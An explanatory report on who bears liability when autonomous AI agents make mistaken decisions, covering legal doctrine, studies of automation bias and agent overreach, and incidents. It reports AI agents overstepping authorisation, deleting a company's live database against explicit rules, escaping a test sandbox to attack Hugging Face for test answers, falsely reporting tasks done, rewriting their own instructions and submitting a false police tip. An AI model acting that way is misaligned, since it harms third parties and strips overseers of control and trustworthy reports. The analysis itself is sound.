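# Liability for harm caused by the mistaken decisions of autonomous AI systems

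## What an autonomous decision is, and how liability works

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss. Courts decided long ago who has that duty when a car, a medicine or an employee causes damage. They have far less experience with artificial intelligence systems that act on a company's behalf, which are now common. Most of these systems are AI agents. There is no settled definition of an agent, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes agents as systems that usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. An agent can change a customer's record or make a payment. Some of its decisions will be wrong, and often no person will have checked them before they take effect.

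An autonomous decision is a choice by an AI system that takes effect without a person approving it first. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* defines "autonomous" similarly, as operating with little or no human direction or control in real time.

### Who approves what

Systems differ in how much they leave to a person. Some only advise, as when a program marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist decides what to do about it. Others act unless someone stops them, as when an agent announces that it will place an order at noon and places it if nobody objects. Others act without telling anyone first, and the person in charge finds out from the log, if at all.

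Engineers have drawn up finer scales than this for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines. For AI agents, both that framework and the Singapore guidance draw on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role its user plays. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

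These labels describe systems, but liability usually depends on one particular decision, and the same agent can make some decisions autonomously and others only with human approval. For example, if an agent must ask before paying any bill above 10,000 euros, each smaller bill it pays without asking is an autonomous decision.

A human signature on a decision may also mean very little. British data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them, including the rights to contest it and to have a human step in. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out a practical test of whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority,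 discretion and competence to change it. Its example is a hiring manager whose software scores applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, although a human clicked the button. Configuring the scoring does not count as meaningful involvement either, because people did that long before any real candidate applied. Most of the employers the regulator dealt with had believed that their software merely supported decisions.

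For the intelligence services, the same Act has a looser test, under which a decision does not count as automated if the process merely gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The two tests give different results for systems that act unless stopped. If a refusal letter goes out at noon unless an official objects, and no official reads it, the refusal is automated under the general test but not under the looser one. The general test fits the idea of an autonomous decision better, because someone who could have objected but never looked has not approved anything.

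Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended. This matters for liability because a court can ask whether the person who decided to remove the approval step was careless. IMDA also separates autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, from an agent's "action-space", which depends on the tools and permissions it is given. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage the data in it, even if its reasoning goes badly wrong.

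Another approach is to start from the technology itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement published in July 2026 on how English law would treat harm that nobody intended, defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the statement, autonomy leads to difficulties because the relationship between inputs and outputs is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over outputs. The January draft explained the word more directly. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the draft described an autonomous thing as one that can produce outputs nobody determined or programmed in advance.

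The two approaches cover some of the same systems, but not all. A program that reorders aspirin whenever stock falls below a hundred boxes acts without approval, but anyone can trace a bad order to the rule and to whoever wrote it. A scan-reading system may be completely opaque but only give advice. The hard cases are unpredictable systems whose actions nobody checks beforehand.

### The pharmacy case and the four roles

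This invented case can be used to compare who pays under different rules. A pharmacy chain runs an ordering agent sold by a small software firm. The agent uses a model trained by an AI laboratory. Without anyone's approval, the agent sends out repeat prescriptions at double strength. A patient ends up in hospital, with losses of 80,000 euros, and the chain loses 200,000 euros in stock and refunds. While trying to fix the resulting shortage, the agent alters the records of a wholesaler that has no connection with the chain, costing the wholesaler 50,000 euros.

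The laboratory is the developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model. The software firm is the integrator, which builds a product or service on someone else's model. The chain is the deployer, meaning the business, public body or person that puts the system into use. The wholesaler is a third party because it has suffered harm and has no contract with any of the other three. The patient has no contract with the laboratory or the software firm either. Whether the patient has one with the chain depends on how the country supplies and pays for medicines.

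Real supply chains are often longer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the participants that the Taskforce's statement recognises, including the suppliers of training data and the companies that host the system. One company can also fill two roles, as a bank does when it builds an agent for its own use on a model it licenses. An agent's immediate user may be another agent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a general chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist one. A claimant still has to trace the harm to a person or a company, because an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be sued.

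### Kinds of error

The pharmacy case doesn't show why the agent doubled the dose. The agent may have misjudged a fact, reading ten milligrams in the patient's file as twenty. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how New York City's MyCity chatbot made similar mistakes about the law, telling business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot only gave advice, but an agent with the same false belief and access to the payroll could have taken the money.

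Or the agent may have misread an instruction. Suppose a manager had told it to "double up on repeats before the holiday", meaning two packs for each patient, and it doubled the strength instead. The agent had the facts right but misunderstood what the manager wanted, which IMDA calls semantic misalignment. The patient takes the same tablets either way, but an inquiry would have different questions to answer. A misread file raises questions about the model and how the software firm connected it to the chain's data. The holiday message also raises a question about the manager's wording.

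With the wholesaler's records, by contrast, the agent may have understood that there was a shortage and that the chain wanted it fixed, but it then did something nobody had authorised. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a small real example from Australia. A user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another person's place. Technical access does not settle whether an action was authorised, because a system may be able to reach records that nobody meant it to touch.

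It can be hard to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or exceeded it. Departures from a detailed procedure are easy to identify, but if the chain told the agent to use its own judgment, people can disagree in good faith about what the chain had authorised.

All of these differ from a sound decision that turns out badly. If the agent had sent the correct strength and the patient had reacted to an ingredient, with no warning in the file, the patient would be just as ill. But the agent would have made no mistake, because a careful pharmacist with the same information would have sent the same tablets. A patient who notices the double strength and throws the tablets away has little or nothing to claim for, even though the decision was bad. Since people tend to judge decisions by their results, a court has to look at what the file showed at the time, and with an opaque system it may have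 trouble finding out how the agent interpreted that information.

### What a claimant must show

In English law, the person who suffers a loss bears it by default. To pass it to someone else, they must have a legal ground for doing so and prove the facts behind that ground on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the facts are more likely true than not.

Contract is the first such ground. The claimant must show an agreement with the defendant, a broken promise and a loss that the breach caused. A supplier that promises only reasonable skill and care is not in breach if it was careful. HSF Kramer gives the example of a supplier that warrants a certain level of accuracy, which is in breach if its system falls short, however careful it was. Contracts can also cap or exclude liability, within legal limits. A stranger to the contract generally cannot sue on it, so the wholesaler could not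 rely on the software firm's promises to the chain.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone the defendant had a duty to protect, and the claimant doesn't need a contract with the defendant. According to A&O Shearman, it requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. Foreseeable roughly means that a reasonable person could have expected harm of that kind. For causation, courts usually apply the "but for" test. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that under this test the defendant is liable only if the claimant would have avoided the loss but for what the defendant did or failed to do.

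Each difficulty on the Taskforce's list makes one of these elements harder to establish. An unpredictable system makes it harder to say what anyone should have foreseen. Opaque reasoning makes it harder to say what the agent would have done with better data or tighter limits, and the "but for" test depends on knowing that. Where users have little control over the output, it is harder to say what a careful user would have done differently.

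Negligence law also restricts claims for pure economic loss, which is money lost without an injury to a person or damage to property. For these claims, English courts generally require a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. This restriction does not affect the patient's claim, which follows from a bodily injury, but it may apply to the wholesaler's unless a court treats altered records as damaged property.

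Under product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than the public may reasonably expect, and that the defect caused the harm. If so, the maker is liable even if it took reasonable care. But the rules cover only some losses (in Britain, death, personal injury and damage to private property), and countries differ on whether software counts as a product.

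Lawyers often call product liability "strict", a term that causes confusion. Strict liability means liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. In its purest form, the claimant doesn't have to show a defect either, only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. The textbook examples are blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Axios describes the choice between strict liability and liability only for failing to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute about AI agents.

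Two further doctrines affect who pays and how much. Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another commits, so a pharmacy chain may have to pay when its pharmacist carelessly misuses an AI agent. Contributory negligence reduces what a claimant recovers when the claimant was partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

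### What damages are for

Damages are the money a court orders a liable defendant to pay. Most obviously, they compensate the injured person, restoring them, as far as money can, to the position they would have been in without the harm. They also deter, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for possible causes before it releases a product. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants liability to compensate people harmed by AI systems and to give producers and users a reason to be careful. The third purpose, fairness, is harder to define. Most people feel that a loss should fall on whoever was responsible for it, or at least on someone who stood to gain from the risk, before it falls on a bystander.

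One rule may not serve all of these purposes. A public fund could pay the patient within weeks without giving anyone a reason to change the agent. A fine would penalize the chain but leave the wholesaler 50,000 euros short. A laboratory that had tested its model as thoroughly as anyone knew how might compensate the patient and the wholesaler in full and still object, with some justification, that it could have done nothing more.

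## Why mistakes made without a human check cause concern

In most pharmacies, someone checks each prescription before the patient gets it. That person will sometimes miss a doubled dose, but the check is a chance to correct the mistake before it harms anyone. If a pharmacy chain lets an AI agent send out repeat prescriptions without this check, it may not learn of a mistake until a hospital calls.

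### What changes when nobody checks

The damage from a mistake depends on how fast the system works and how long it takes someone to notice. If a fault makes every dose wrong and nobody notices for three hours, a pharmacist who fills 20 prescriptions an hour would send out 60 incorrect ones, while an agent that handles 1,000 an hour would send out 3,000. Staff can undo some of this, for example by restoring a wholesaler's records from a backup or stopping parcels that are still in the post, but they can't recall tablets that patients have already swallowed.

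Copies of a system also share its flaws. Pharmacists make mistakes for separate reasons, because one is tired and another misreads a label. But every branch that runs the same agent has the same weakness, including the branches of other chains that bought it. If a chain has 1,000 branches, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error on any given day, and the errors are unrelated, it can expect about one error a day and a day with more than five roughly once in four or five years. If a single shared flaw causes all the errors and strikes everywhere at once with the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the average is the same, but most days have no errors and about once in three years all 1,000 branches go wrong together. A shared flaw does have the advantage that a single repair fixes every copy, which is impossible with pharmacists.

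Long tasks are also a concern because an agent usually works through a chain of steps, each building on the ones before it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that a wrong judgment inside a business process may not stay isolated, because later rounds of action and re-planning can build on it. If each step is right with probability p, a task of n steps finishes without error with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step task has about a 60% chance of finishing without error. At 99.9% the chance is about 95%, and at 95% it is under 8%.

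This formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody, including the agent, corrects them, and neither assumption is safe. Errors may cluster. For example, if one task in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly, reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of tasks finish without an error. At the other extreme, if no task contains more than one error, only half finish without one. An agent that repairs half of its errors before they do any harm has an effective reliability of 99.5% per step, and would finish about 78% of 50-step tasks. So the 60% figure illustrates how small errors add up, but it isn't a prediction of how any particular agent will perform. A person who checks the work every ten steps wouldn't make the agent more accurate, but could stop an early error from affecting the rest of the task.

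It can also be hard to find out afterwards why the agent did what it did. A log may show what the agent read and what it then did, but the calculation connecting the two involves billions of numbers. If someone asks the model for an explanation, its answer is more output, which may not match that calculation. Running the case again doesn't always help, because the model may respond differently. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label software tools by the kind of action they could take, and submitted ten difficult tools ten times each. Five of them got different labels on different runs, although each of ten clear-cut tools always got the same label.

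Agents' reports of their own work can be wrong too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed agents that had email accounts and wide control over their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported a task as done when the state of the system showed otherwise. The agents could also rewrite the files that held their own instructions, so an investigator might find different instructions from the ones in force when the error happened. That makes it harder for engineers to fix the fault and for anyone to prove a claim. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't show how common they are. The study also found that one agent successfully set up an email service by working through its own wrong assumptions over several hours.

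### How often agents go wrong

The best evidence of how often agents make mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things that their users haven't authorised. They developed 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks, in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing technical stopped the agents from overstepping, but they could always complete the task without doing so.

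In 19.2% of runs, the agent took an action that the researchers had marked in advance as outside its instructions. The best combination of model and framework did this in 10.5% of runs and the worst in 26.6%. Ability didn't help much. Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks and the fourth 83%, but the agent overstepped in 19.1% of completed tasks. Extra reasoning effort left the rate almost unchanged. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they didn't. However, the researchers didn't control when an agent asked, so asking may not explain the whole difference.

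Zhang and colleagues built 87 matched pairs of tasks. One version of each task contained malicious instructions planted by an outsider, and the other contained only the ordinary pressures of a job. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of the malicious versions and 23.5% of the ordinary ones, so in many real cases there may be no hacker to blame.

The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than 19.2%. The tasks were based on situations where an agent had already gone wrong, which probably raises the figure. But the test counted only actions listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes, so it would miss other kinds of overstepping and problems that build up over a long job. More than a third of the overstepping the test did count happened in tasks where it caused no direct damage to safety or privacy.

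Results also depend heavily on how the user words the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programming agents take actions nobody asked for while doing innocent tasks. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the test has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and products that ask before continuing did much better than more permissive ones. When the researchers removed the sentence saying what the agent was allowed to do, one product's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Users rarely write such a sentence. The pharmacy manager who wants a shortage fixed is unlikely to add that the wholesaler's records are off limits.

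### Whether a human reviewer would catch the mistake

The usual remedy is to add a human check. Whether this works depends partly on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is close to a worst case, since the researchers used the first ten suggestions to win the readers' trust and then misled them in almost a third of the remaining cases.

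Other experiments have found similar but less dramatic effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Showing the AI system's reasons, a natural remedy, can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Overall, the system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right, the system was wrong and one of its sources seemed to support the wrong answer, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, this happened in only 2 of 25. The numbers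 are small, but the difference is very large. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised study, in which visual explanations did not remove the damage from biased recommendations.

The harm also depends on how often the machine is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total, pathologists did harm by adopting the model's error. A reviewer who is too trusting makes little difference when the machine makes few errors, but people also stop checking a machine that is rarely wrong.

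Unlike doctors reading scans, many people who supervise agents have neither the evidence in front of them nor the training to judge it. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the task required. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. In another group, a second model screened the actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven excessive actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Some approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed and many people would welcome. But about a third of those who had to review every action let the agent read private messages.

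They took about 142 seconds over the 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that pace, one person could review about 450 actions an hour without a break. An agent that takes one action a second would need eight such reviewers, and they would still miss many mistakes. Checking a dose against a patient's file takes longer than deciding about an airport lounge pass, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. When an agent works at machine speed, a reviewer can realistically check only a sample of its actions, or the few that cross some threshold, such as a dose above a fixed maximum, and the rest take effect unchecked.

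### The comparison with human error

People also make mistakes, and in medicine AI increasingly outperforms them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's much older o1 model beat physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department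 cases.

If the machine is better on its own, a human check may do harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group, so the physicians who had it must have left a lot of good advice unused. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI also did not automatically do better than AI alone. On this view, requiring a person to approve every decision provides reassurance but leads to avoidable deaths, and it does the most harm where doctors are scarce and patients would wait or get no diagnosis without AI.

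This is a strong argument for using AI in diagnosis but a weaker one for letting agents act alone, because simulated cases leave so much out. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, but hospital doctors can ask a colleague or refer a puzzling patient to a specialist. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, acknowledges that none of the hard cases involved a healthy patient, so the evaluation couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. If the original case didn't include a particular test result, a language model made up a plausible one. No real patient had to undergo an invasive procedure or wait for results, and nobody could get better or worse. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital that should fill some of these gaps.

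The risk also depends on the kind of task. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible conditions a doctor starts from. A diagnosis is still only advice, but a system that could prescribe, place orders and update records could also overstep its instructions, and a mistake at one step could carry over into the next.

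If hospitals got the same results as the simulation, the machine would get 17 out of 100 very hard cases wrong and doctors would get 64 wrong. That is an excellent reason to use the machine, but the 17 patients still have losses, and the averages don't determine who should bear them. Some or all of the 17 could be among the 36 patients whose cases doctors would have got right. A patient in that position is worse off because of the switch and gains nothing from other patients' better results.

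Courts don't normally excuse a bad act because of a good record. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for carelessly injuring the next one. But a good record can help to show that a hospital acted reasonably in relying on the machine, so the 17 patients harmed by its mistakes might recover nothing under negligence law. Strict liability would compensate them, but it could also discourage the hospital from switching to the machine. If only 10 of the doctors' 64 errors were careless, the hospital would pay for 10 patients with the doctors and 17 with the machine, even though the machine would make 47 fewer mistakes.

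## The harm recorded so far

Some of the largest losses from decisions that nobody approved came from simple software, years before companies began selling AI agents. The agents have mostly done less damage so far, but several have harmed people who never chose to use them.

### Money

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the biggest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, published its findings the following year. When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and incoming orders triggered it. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. It produced about four million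 trades from 212 customer orders.

Nobody approved any of these trades, so they were autonomous decisions, even though the program that made them was very simple. Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. It didn't have a second technician check the installation. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made it worse.

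The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to honour the rest. Its shareholders bore most of the loss, because the investors who rescued the firm with $400 million received most of its shares. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty. There was little to dispute in court, since the same company had written the software, run it and lost the money.

### Property and data

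PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds in April 2026. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when one of its credentials failed. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

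The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The disruption lasted about 30 hours. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway later said the data had been recovered. By then the rental firms had already gone through a day of missing reservations.

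At least four companies could have prevented the deletion. Anthropic could have trained a more cautious model, and Cursor could have made its agent ask before deleting anything. PocketOS could have kept a powerful key out of the agent's reach and stored a copy of its data elsewhere. Railway let a single request erase a volume and its backups with no confirmation step, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Crane put more weight on weaknesses like this one than on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable because a confirmation step would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's reasons. But as the founder who had chosen the agent and set up its environment, Crane also had an interest in how people divided the blame.

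The case also involves two of the kinds of error that the pharmacy case raised. The agent acted without authorisation, breaking explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. It also appears to have been wrong about the facts, since it destroyed the live system while trying to repair a test one. Afterwards it produced the "confession" in Crane's title, a list of the rules it had broken, but a model's account of itself is poor evidence of why it acted. The access key is better evidence, since Brinsa points out that the agent broke its instructions without exceeding its access, and that somebody at PocketOS or its suppliers had made that access possible.

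### Rights and income

Under Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their tax records, without using machine learning. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

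Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the second half and reported everything correctly. Averaging their income over the whole year makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. They get a demand for money they never owed, and it stands unless they can produce payslips that may be years old. Staff used to ask employers for these details before raising a debt. When the government removed that step, cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

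Basic arithmetic was enough to find the mistake, and government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the law didn't allow this kind of averaging. The scheme nonetheless claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal. It also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

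Victims got their money back only after bringing a class action. In the 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million. The commission's evidence about what officials had known led to another settlement in 2025, for A$475 million. Taxpayers funded both settlements. Responsibility for Robodebt was still about as easy to assign as it gets in these cases, because one government wrote the rule, ran the system and sent the letters.

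The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a learning system, but it is hard to say what the system decided. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud, and one of its inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why a claim had scored highly. If officials found a fault, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. For years the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law.

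In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a model selected whom to investigate, people decided that there had been wrongdoing, and a harsh rule unrelated to AI turned small faults into ruinous debts. Only the model's selection was an autonomous decision. Without it, officials would still have ruined some families, but probably different ones, and fewer of them would have been foreign nationals. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the authorities took more than a thousand of their children into care. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The data protection regulator also fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but that money stayed within the state.

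In the United States, patients are suing three of the largest health insurers over automated refusals of coverage. The best-known suit concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that the family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Potter is a prominent critic of the industry, but the main facts come from the court case and earlier reporting. The insurer used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

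UnitedHealth has said that the tool only guides its staff and doesn't decide what it covers. Internal documents suggest that staff had little freedom to depart from the tool's estimate. In 2023, the subsidiary that built the tool set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. By the British regulator's test of meaningful human involvement, a refusal made under that pressure could well count as automated, even if a person signed it.

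The lawsuit is also the source of the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving the other 99,800 refusals untested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. A high success rate on appeal is also not unique to this tool. Potter reports that private Medicare plans as a whole refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. With so few patients appealing, many who would have won probably never tried.

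A federal judge in Minnesota let some of the claims against UnitedHealth go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Law360 also reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered the company to hand over internal records about the tool. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents that said clinicians would make the decisions. The dispute is therefore partly about a broken promise, and the patients may not need to prove that the tool was inaccurate.

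*The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the two parallel cases. One is against Humana, which used the same tool. The other is against Cigna, whose doctors, according to the complaint, used a different system to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. All three suits were still pending in late September 2026, so the patients and their families have borne the loss so far.

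### Third parties

In August 2026, Australian media reported the fitness-class case mentioned earlier as the country's first known case of an AI agent attacking a computer system on its own initiative. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude through a platform called OpenClaw, booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It then removed another customer to improve its user's position on a waiting list.

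Accounts differ on what the user asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list. According to AusCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security response team, he only asked whether it could improve his position, and the agent described removing the other person as a test. He would be harder to blame on AusCERT's account, because the agent would have acted on a question rather than carried out an instruction by improper means. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), says that he didn't explicitly approve the removal and that the agent couldn't undo it.

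The other customer lost a place on a waiting list. Nobody would sue over that, even if agents did the same thing to 10,000 people.

A far more serious intrusion took place a month earlier, in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of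 Modal, a cloud company.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to carry out the attack. Most of them already had the correct answers, and the attack did not improve their scores. One agent's written reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

OpenAI could have stopped it earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents getting onto the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI identified its agents as the cause on 20 July and made this public the next day.

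OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training and tightened its security. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

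Hugging Face was in much the same position as the wholesaler in the pharmacy case. It had taken no part in the test, and much of its loss would have been staff time and exposed data, which are harder to price than a broken machine. Responsibility is easier to assign, because OpenAI had trained the models and designed and run the test, so it couldn't blame a careless customer.

Anthropic disclosed a series of smaller cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on outside servers, submitting forms on real websites and accessing data that was restricted or for sale. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

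In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later.

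Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the detail that matters most for liability. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Plainly nobody at Anthropic wanted a false witness statement, but the company had sent a model to act on real websites with nobody watching, and its list of prohibitions left a gap that a careful person might have noticed.

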